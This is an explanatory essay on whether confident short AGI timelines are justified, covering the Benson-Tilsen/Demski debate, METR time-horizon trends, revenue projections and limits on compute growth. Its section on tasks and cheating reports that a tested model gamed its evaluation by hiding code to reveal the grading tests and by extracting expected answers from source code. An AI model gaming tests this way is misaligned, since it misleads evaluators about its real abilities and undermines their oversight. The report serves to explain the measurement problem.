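# Arguments for and against confident short AGI timelines

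## What a confident short timeline claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody knows when it will arrive or whether current methods can produce it. Informed guesses, which forecasters call timelines, range from the next few years to late in the century. *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, revised October 2026), an essay from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how short timelines have recently become much more common. In 2014 its author thought AGI was very unlikely to arrive within five years. By January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed that the company knew how to build AGI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected powerful systems in two or three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had shortened his estimate from at least ten years to probably three to five.

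A confident short timeline assigns at least 80% probability to AGI arriving within ten years, or more than 50% to it arriving within five. This is a stronger claim than "AGI might come soon". Whether it is right matters for AI safety work, because a project that needs twenty years to produce results is valuable if AGI arrives in 2050 but almost worthless if it arrives in 2029.

### Sixty per cent against four

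*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) is a written debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two researchers concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, held over several weeks that summer. Demski largely accepted the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superhuman AI within a few years. He began with roughly even odds on a general intelligence that improves itself without limit by 2029, and for much of the debate the two used a figure of 60% by 2030. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the work then under way at OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%. In the comments, he put his overall figure at around 0.5% to 1%.

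Benson-Tilsen and Demski both think AGI could arrive early. Benson-Tilsen insists that the probability is well above 0.1%, and that a risk of that size to everyone alive is already reason to stop. He objects to how high Demski's number is. If Demski had said 10%, he writes, he would have disagreed but had trouble finding anything definite to argue about. He would also have disputed 15%, but would not have found it so anomalous. At around 25%, he would expect the two of them to be able to trace their disagreement to a specific belief. He argues that general intelligence needs several ideas that nobody can show we have, which leads him to a wide range of possible dates more than to a late one.

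Demski granted that if bigger training runs were the only change up to July 2030, he would give superhuman AI no more than a 10% chance by then. The rest of his probability depended on new training techniques and on AI tools that speed up the search for them. When he worked through the next few years step by step, he found that either one or two such techniques would have to be enough, or scaling alone would have to produce superhuman AI before the money ran out around 2028. He lowered his estimate to about 30%, although no new experiment had appeared. He had admitted at the outset that his median moved between single-digit years and decades depending on whom he had last talked to, which suggests that any one person's figure deserves limited weight.

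A low probability also needs an argument. Someone who gives a particular research programme a 4% chance of reaching AGI in five years is 96% sure that it will not, and 80,000 Hours considers any probability below 10% for AGI before 2030 clearly overconfident. Benson-Tilsen would answer that complicated things do not arise by default, so the burden of proof is on whoever predicts one. The dialogue is also more than a year old. In it, Demski complained that language models could not prove a new theorem without making a basic logical error. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics. Whether this should change a sceptic's mind depends on their reasons for doubt.

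### What is supposed to arrive

The two men also disagreed about terms. Demski wanted to call the chatbots of 2025 AGI, since they are far more general than a chess engine, and to keep "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for a system that does almost anything better than humans. Benson-Tilsen refused, because much of their argument was about whether the chatbots were general at all. So Demski's 60% was for a milestone at least as hard as AGI in the ordinary sense, which commits him to at least 60% for AGI as well. Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, defines AGI by how a system changes the world. Such a system works out how to work things out, as humanity has done, and then uses the results to build powerful artifacts.

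Transformative AI is any AI whose effects on the world are very large, such as a doubling of the pace of technological progress, whether or not the system is general. Benson-Tilsen's example is a fairly narrow program that searches arrangements of atoms and finds a way to manufacture with atomic precision. Such a program could remake or destroy industry even if it couldn't write a letter.

A third milestone, the automated coder, comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as an AI so capable that the leading company, if forced to choose, would fire its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for coding. The group uses "AGI" to mean "top-expert-dominating AI", a system at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter standard than matching people in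 general.

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided AI that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The 10% dates, which matter more to anyone worried about early arrival, were 2027 and 2037. These gaps are larger than one would expect, because a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation.

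People who expect AI to automate AI research place the milestones much closer together. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028, and the even-odds date given in the comments for top-expert-dominating AI was about July 2029. The roughly one-year gap is itself a forecast of how fast research will go once machines write the code, so a sceptic might accept the date for the coder and still put AGI decades later.

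Some definitions also include conditions that have little to do with ability. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. That date is compatible with a forecast of an automated coder in 2028, because the two forecasts are about different systems.

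### A timeline is a spread of dates

A full timeline is a probability distribution over all possible dates, including "never". The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The tails, the early and late ends, often matter more for planning. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts advises against reporting the median alone and suggests giving two points on the distribution. It summarizes the survey by saying that researchers think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will become feasible by 2048, and probable (80%) by 2103, a 55-year spread that a single year would hide.

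A distribution over arrival dates can be broken into annual probabilities, each of which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Suppose the annual probability stays at 10%. The chance that AGI has not arrived is then 90% after one year, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% after two years, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, after ten. So the chance of arrival within ten years is about 65%. Adding the ten probabilities to get 100% is a common mistake. In general, with a constant annual probability *p*, the chance of arrival within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

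Sixty-five per cent in ten years is a short timeline, but by the definition above it is not a confident one. To reach 80% in ten years takes an annual probability of about 15%, and to pass one half in five years takes about 13%. The same arithmetic turns the figures from the 2025 dialogue into yearly chances:

| Chance within five years | Equivalent constant chance per year | Chance within ten years at that rate |
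|---|---|---|
| 60% (Demski's earlier figure) | 17% | 84% |
| 30% (Demski's final figure) | 7% | 51% |
| 15% (still too high for Benson-Tilsen) | 3% | 28% |
| 4% (Benson-Tilsen's ceiling for current laboratory work) | 0.8% | 8% |

The right-hand column is only arithmetic, because there is no reason why the yearly chance should stay constant. Benson-Tilsen asked Demski whether he assumed a one-in-ten chance of AGI every year or expected something special before 2030. Demski said he expected something special. Companies have been multiplying the computing power behind their largest models at a rate they cannot afford for much longer, so progress should slow when the money runs short. If all that spending had still not produced AGI, that would also be evidence against the method. Benson-Tilsen doubted that the yearly chance would fall so sharply, since the missing piece might be a small tweak,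 a large one, or anything between. Demski replied that the sudden part of the drop came from the limit on spending, and that his doubts about the method came in more gradually. 80,000 Hours also expects the annual probability to drop if AI cannot contribute substantially to AI research by about 2028–2032.

A second example shows how a falling rate affects the tail. If the annual probability is 12% for five years and 3% after that, the median falls in the seventh year, as it does with a constant 10%. But the cumulative probability reaches 80% in the sixteenth year under the constant rate and in the thirty-seventh under the falling rate. Two people with the same median could therefore have very different reasons to fund slow research.

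Benson-Tilsen's distribution has the opposite shape. In his earlier essay he gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next ten to fifteen years and a further 40–45% in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075 and a long tail. Spread evenly, that is at most about 1% a year at first and 1–1.5% later. The yearly chance rises because he thinks the field lacks some ideas and will need time to find them.

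A forecast may also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat it. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated its dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back. On that assumption, one of its forecasters gives a 60% chance that the automated coder arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it arrives by January 2035. Anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely should expect later dates, even if they accept the rest of the forecast.

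### How current systems work

Much of the disagreement is about whether present methods can produce AGI. The leading systems start as large language models, which companies then develop in stages that 80,000 Hours describes.

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers give a stretch of text to a neural network, which consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network predicts the next fragment, and software compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the parameters slightly so that the same passage would produce a better prediction next time. After trillions of fragments, the result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and argument but will continue a text with rubbish as readily as with sense, because the internet text it was trained on contains both.

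To make the model useful, companies add reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters judge which of several outputs is most helpful, and training adjusts the parameters to make outputs of that kind more likely. In practice, companies train a second model to imitate the raters, because human judgement is slow and expensive.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks began to work well in 2024. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can verify, such as one in mathematics or coding, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the answer is correct, training makes similar reasoning more likely, and the process repeats many thousands of times. Engineers can also use the successful solutions to train the next model. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-4o into o1, which scored 70% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, about as well as people with PhDs in the relevant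 field. GPT-4 had done little better than chance on the same test in 2023. This kind of training now uses more than half of all training compute.

Demski compares these stages by asking what the highest level each could reach is. Pretraining can at best match what people have produced in large quantities. Human ratings raise the limit to what people can recognise as good, since recognising a good proof is easier than finding one. Automatic checks raise it again to whatever a program can test, which can be far beyond human performance. Much of the remaining dispute is about work that nobody can write a test for. Training on checkable problems does seem to carry over to other work to some extent. For example, o1 also got better at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it.

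The other two improvements apply when the model is running. One is to let it reason for longer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems rose steadily as it used up to 100 times more reasoning than normal. A user can also have a model attempt a problem many times and take the most frequent answer. These better answers cost more money, but the model's parameters don't change. The model loses most of what it learns during a task when the task ends, unless something outside the model stores it.

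Developers build an agent by connecting a model to a memory and to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model drafts a plan, takes an action, stores the result in the memory and revises the plan, repeating this until it reaches the goal or gives up. Small gains in reliability matter because errors compound over many steps. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing a twenty-step task from about 12% to about 82%. This may partly explain why agents disappointed most people in 2025 but many software engineers found them extremely useful by early 2026.

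### Questions for a judge of the claim

Someone who hears "80% within ten years" can start by asking whether trends in what AI systems can do would reach AGI in that time if they continued, and whether those trends measure the right abilities. The trends depend on growth in computing power, money and research staff, so the reader can then ask how long these can keep growing as they have. If their growth slows around 2030, AI might make up the difference by doing part of the research itself. Judging that possibility requires an estimate of how much AI speeds up research today and how quickly the speed-up is growing.

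Anyone judging a short timeline also has to weigh the objections to it. One is Benson-Tilsen's view that language models lack the core of intelligence and that more of the same will not supply it. Another is that, even if they don't lack it, they will fail at most jobs because they cannot learn on the job or cope with messy work. Critics have named such gaps before and later models have closed them, a pattern called whack-a-mole, and the judge has to decide how far it justifies expecting the remaining gaps to close on schedule. One needs answers to all of this before assigning probabilities to particular years.

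Even if people agreed on a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive, they would still have to decide how to act on it. They would need to estimate how much good a given piece of safety work does if AGI comes early, compared with the same effort if it comes late, and decide how projects, funders and people choosing a career should divide their effort between the two cases.

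## Extrapolate the measured trends

The simplest argument for a short timeline extrapolates from past progress and doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. AI systems have improved at a steady or rising rate for several years, and 80,000 Hours argues that the same trends may only have to continue for a few more years to produce AGI, or something close to it. To check this, a forecaster has to pick a quantity, measure its growth, decide what value would count as AGI and calculate when the trend would reach it. Forecasters most often pick the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figures come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

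### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks. For example, training a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to the news site The Decoder in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. AI models attempt the same tasks, and a program scores each attempt. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, METR (2025) reported that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than completing single steps.

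METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ), where *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon, where the curve passes through 80%, is *h* divided by 4¹ᐟᵏ. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, although people often read the chart as showing how long the model spends working.

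The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers determine the curve (*k* is about 0.58), and if the curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. This matters for AGI because few employers would keep someone who failed half their tasks.

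### How fast the horizon doubles

The journalist Timothy B. Lee lists METR's 50% time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon rose 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, which is seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months.

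Fits to other periods give different rates. 80,000 Hours puts the doubling time at seven months before 2024 and four months since. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and its fit to models released from 2024 onwards gave a doubling time of 89 days. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year, a four-month one by 8, and an 89-day one by 17.

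METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, the fast recent trend has not slowed.

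### From three hours to a working year

Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours and wrote its essay, projects the 80% figure, the more cautious choice. METR put that figure at 3.1 hours in May 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or about 5.75 doublings away. At four months per doubling, that takes 23 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 9.33 doublings away.

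| Doubling time | 80% success on month-long tasks | 80% success on year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| 3.6 months | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 |

80,000 Hours reaches a similar result, with AI completing roughly month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. METR has given a looser timeframe, writing in the announcement of a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, that AI agents may match human researchers on challenging months-long projects "in under a decade" if recent trends hold.

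An error in the starting value changes such a projection only slightly. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would bring every date in the table forward by less than three months. The choice of doubling time has a much larger effect, moving the year-long milestone by over three years. The success rate matters too. If Astra's working-week horizon is for 50% success, as METR's headline figures usually are, then month-long tasks at 50% are only two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, that milestone would arrive around April 2027, nine months before the 80% date with the same doubling time.

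METR's tasks come from coding, cybersecurity and AI research, so these dates are not dates for AGI. Todd connects them to AGI in two ways. First, a model that can do month-long tasks of this kind may be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, and a company could run millions of copies of it to speed up research. Second, a model that can do year-long coding tasks can probably do messier office work lasting days or weeks, which he calls close to AGI but not quite AGI. He adds that the trend might accelerate, since a model that can manage a month of work may already have most of the skills needed for a year of it. This is a guess, because nobody has yet given models large numbers of tasks that long.

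### A broader index

Using the Epoch Capabilities Index would reduce the dependence on METR's tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

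By Naam's rule of thumb, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. Fourteen points a year is then 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year is one every 3.7 months. The agreement with METR's recent rate is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence because the rule comes from METR's data. The index also can't directly show how close a model is to AGI. It ranks models and tracks their movement on a statistical scale, but no score corresponds to being able to do almost all cognitive work.

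Sources disagree about whether the index has accelerated. 80,000 Hours describes Mythos as significantly ahead of trend on a composite of benchmarks, while Marcus, relying on a graph by Naam, says it was not far off trend on Epoch's index. Anthropic keeps its own index, which METR examined inside the company between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI) adds that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR included the newest unreleased models. METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would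 make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

Todd also projects the revenue of the leading AI companies, which is running at about $100 billion a year and has grown more than threefold annually for over four years. He argues revenue is the hardest benchmark to game, because businesses won't keep paying for models that don't help them. If the trend continues, revenue will reach $10 trillion a year around 2030. 80,000 Hours thinks a system earning that much could probably do most remote jobs, which it counts as nearly AGI.

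Revenue has to grow a hundredfold to go from $100 billion to $10 trillion, which takes ln 100 / ln *g* years at a constant annual growth factor *g*. Starting from October 2026, growth of 3x a year would take 4.2 years, reaching $10 trillion in December 2030. Todd also notes that growth has sped up, from 3x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025 and 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. At 5.5x a year, it would take 2.7 years, until June 2029. If growth fell to 2x a year, it would take until 2033, and at 1.5x, until 2038.

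The case for treating $10 trillion of AI revenue as a sign of AGI rests on roughly ruling out other figures. Todd says $100 trillion seems too high, because it would be close to the output of the whole world economy, and $1 trillion seems too low. White-collar workers receive about 25% of world output in wages, and $10 trillion is a little under 10%. A system that had just become able to do most white-collar work would not yet have spread to every firm, so its early revenue should be well below the full wage bill. Automation would also make the work cheaper, so AI might replace $25 trillion of labour and still earn $10 trillion or less.

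Todd calls the threshold an order-of-magnitude guess, and a tenfold error in it would move the date by about two years at 3x growth. A more serious problem is that revenue depends on how many people buy a product as well as on what it can do. A very good tool that still needed a human supervisor could earn trillions if every office worker in the world used it, but fierce price competition could keep the revenue from real AGI low. The projection also assumes part of what it is meant to show. Todd accepts that revenue growth would slow if AI stopped improving, so anyone who expects AI's abilities to stall should expect revenue growth to slow too. Revenue so far is good evidence that the models have become more useful, but it doesn't show whether another hundredfold increase is available from the same source.

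### Too few long tasks, and models that cheat

The METR projection has a practical weakness in that it relies on few very long tasks, which matter most to it. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but according to The Decoder only five of the 228 tasks run to 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

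With so few hard tasks, a couple of lucky successes can change the estimate a lot. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 13 times the bottom, which is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month rate. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The tasks METR added in November should help, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them, and any error in those estimates becomes an error in the horizon.

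Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would be marked on, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on whether METR counted such runs as failures, counted them as successes or discarded them. That range spans about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the four-month rate, and METR did not consider any of the estimates reliable.

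### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Even a precise horizon would describe only the sort of task in METR's collection. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin uses METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or sensible value judgements. None involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin adds that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers, and he thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

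That goes too far if the gap between tidy and messy tasks stays about the same. If the horizon on messy work is ten times shorter than METR's figure, the projection needs 3.3 more doublings, which delays every milestone by 13 months at the four-month rate and by 23 months at the seven-month rate. 80,000 Hours reports that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its set and in the other domains it has measured, even though models perform worse there. This suggests that messy work would follow the same trend one to two years later.

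Newer data from inside the AI companies suggest a larger gap. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The METR horizons estimated from Epoch scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR bases task lengths on the times of generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can often finish much faster. From 16 minutes in October 2026, a working month is 9.3 doublings away. At one doubling every four months, agents would get there in November 2029 instead of April 2028.

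Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if models are improving faster at long tasks than they are becoming dependable at short ones. Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, with a record 50% horizon and an 80% horizon no better than that of older models. As iXBT notes, OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to the agents, so neither trend reliably isolates improvement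 in the agents.

METR has begun to test judgement directly. For the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did see some improvement, rating the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models had been "clearly below" it. Two ratings a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

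The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR experiment, which compared what people and AI agents must spend to get the same improvement. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 and estimated the budget below which the AI achieved more for the money than people did. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real gains of about 1% and 1.5% on a program that people had already improved many times.

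### A short run of fast years

The fastest doubling times come from less than three years of data, and those years may have been unusual. In 2024, reinforcement learning used a tiny share of the computing power for training, so companies could increase it much faster than their total. Reinforcement learning now uses most of that computing power, so 80,000 Hours expects it to grow only as fast as the total from here on. Todd replies that researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two, usually when an old one was running out.

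A slowdown starting in May 2028 would delay the year-long milestone but not the month-long one. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months until then, it reaches about 200 hours, just past the working month. If each doubling after that takes a year, the horizon reaches year-long tasks in September 2031 instead of June 2029.

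## Check how long compute, money and research staff can keep growing

AI's abilities have improved as three inputs have grown exponentially: computing power (compute), the money that pays for it, and the researchers who look for better methods. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute available for training and running AI triples every year. In early 2025, spending on AI chips was doubling each year while the chips became about 1.6 times as efficient, so most of the growth came from buying more chips, and spending can't keep doubling every year for long.

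This is why many forecasters put unusually high probability on AGI arriving in the years to about 2030. If AGI needs some unknown further amount of compute and research, the industry is now working through the possible amounts faster than ever, so it is more likely to reach the required amount in a given year now than it will be once growth slows.

### What the next training systems would cost

Abram Demski's view that the years before 2030 are special relies on Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), which compares the clusters of chips on which companies train their largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The site planned for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, with roughly 160 times the compute of the GPT-4 cluster, or growth of 3.55x a year.

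A dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much compute each year, so the rest of the growth in compute has to come from bigger budgets. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and one for 2026 costs $22–28 billion. On the same path, it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks probably can't happen unless AI is much more capable by then. If budgets stopped growing after 2028, repeating the 2,000-fold increase in compute between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

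Money looks less scarce now than it did when Nesov wrote. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading AI companies' revenue could reach trillions of dollars a year within one to three years if it keeps growing at its recent rate. But a further hundredfold increase in training compute after 2028 would require trillions of dollars, an investment comparable to the building of the railways. Revenue from each generation of models has to pay for the next. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects slower growth than Nesov's original trend, with training systems that draw 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 5 gigawatts between 2029 and 2031. After that, pretraining compute would grow little faster than chips get cheaper.

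Investors are also unlikely to commit such sums in one go, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. They are more likely to fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. The trouble is that each stage takes longer than the last, because larger projects run into slower kinds of construction:

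| What a company has to do | Its investment in compute | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

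Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Lead times can also shrink, as xAI showed when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. As of mid-2025, companies could also keep expanding their training runs for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the compute they already had, so this source of growth should be running out about now.

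### Chips, lithography and electricity

Even with unlimited money, companies would be limited by the supply of chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of the world's leading AI chips. Until recently, its most advanced production lines mostly made chips for mobile phones, so AI chip production could grow by taking capacity from phones. AI chips now use about half the capacity of those lines, according to 80,000 Hours. After one more doubling, AI chip production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

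Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the advanced ones. Even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year. A commenter on Nesov's post reached the same 1.56 by assuming 30% more production and 20% better hardware each year. In the exchange that followed, the estimated date of the second 2,000-fold increase moved from 2050 to about 2045.

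Electricity is a softer limit. Even if AI chip sales stay at their current level, the chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold expansion by 2030 would raise that to at least 40%. This would require many new power stations, which regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so 80,000 Hours thinks companies could pay two or three times the normal price for it. Spending more might also ease the chip limit. TSMC has invested $150 billion in the last five years, a small sum if AI earns trillions, though a new factory would still take several years to build.

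### Researchers and text

Better algorithms have improved AI about as much as extra compute has. The compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen tenfold every two years. But each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so a constant rate of progress requires ever more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate, it would have 30,000 in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033. Not all of them are researchers, and nobody knows how many people in the field advance AI's abilities. 80,000 Hours expects growth in research staff to continue to the end of the decade and slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace some of the researchers by then.

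Nesov also expects companies to run out of text. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their network for each token (fragment of text). This saves compute but can require six times as much training data for each parameter in use. He calculates that a very sparse model trained on the 2026 system would ideally need 400 trillion tokens. Two large models released in spring 2025 were trained on 36 and 40 trillion. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, which would cover half of the 400 trillion, but a model trained on the 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion. Todd, at 80,000 Hours, thinks that training new models on older ones' correct solutions largely solves the shortage, though this helps less with work that no program can check.

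### What slower growth does to a timeline

A simple model turns these limits into probabilities by assuming that AGI, if it has not already arrived, is equally likely to arrive during each further tenfold increase in compute. A tenfold increase takes 2.1 years at 3x a year and 5.2 years at 1.56x. If growth slows from 3x to 1.56x, the annual probability of AGI therefore falls to about 40% of its former level (ln 1.56 / ln 3). The table starts from an annual probability of 10% at today's growth rate.

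| Growth in compute per year | Time for a hundredfold increase | Annual probability of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 3x (today) | 4.2 years | 10% |
| 1.56x (20% more chips, each 30% better) | 10.4 years | 4.2% |
| 1.4x (Nesov's rate once budgets stop growing) | 13.7 years | 3.2% |
| 1.2x (more chips, but no better ones) | 25.3 years | 1.7% |

Suppose compute grows 3x a year until October 2029 and 1.56x a year after that. The chance of AGI within the first three years is 27%, the same as without a slowdown. The chance within ten years falls from 65% to 46%. The median moves from 2033 to 2038, and the year the chance reaches 80% moves from 2042 to 2060.

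So the argument supports both sides. If AGI arrives within ten years, the chance that it comes in the first three is 59% with the slowdown and 42% without it, which supports planning around the next few years. But the slowdown also makes a long wait much more likely if AGI doesn't arrive in those years.

The slowdown also makes a confident short timeline harder to defend. A constant 15% annual chance of AGI gives an 80% chance within ten years and a 38% chance by October 2029. With the slowdown, reaching 80% within ten years requires a 24% annual chance until October 2029, which gives a 56% chance by then. Anyone who accepts this model and still claims 80% within ten years has to believe that AGI will probably arrive within three.

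### What the model leaves out

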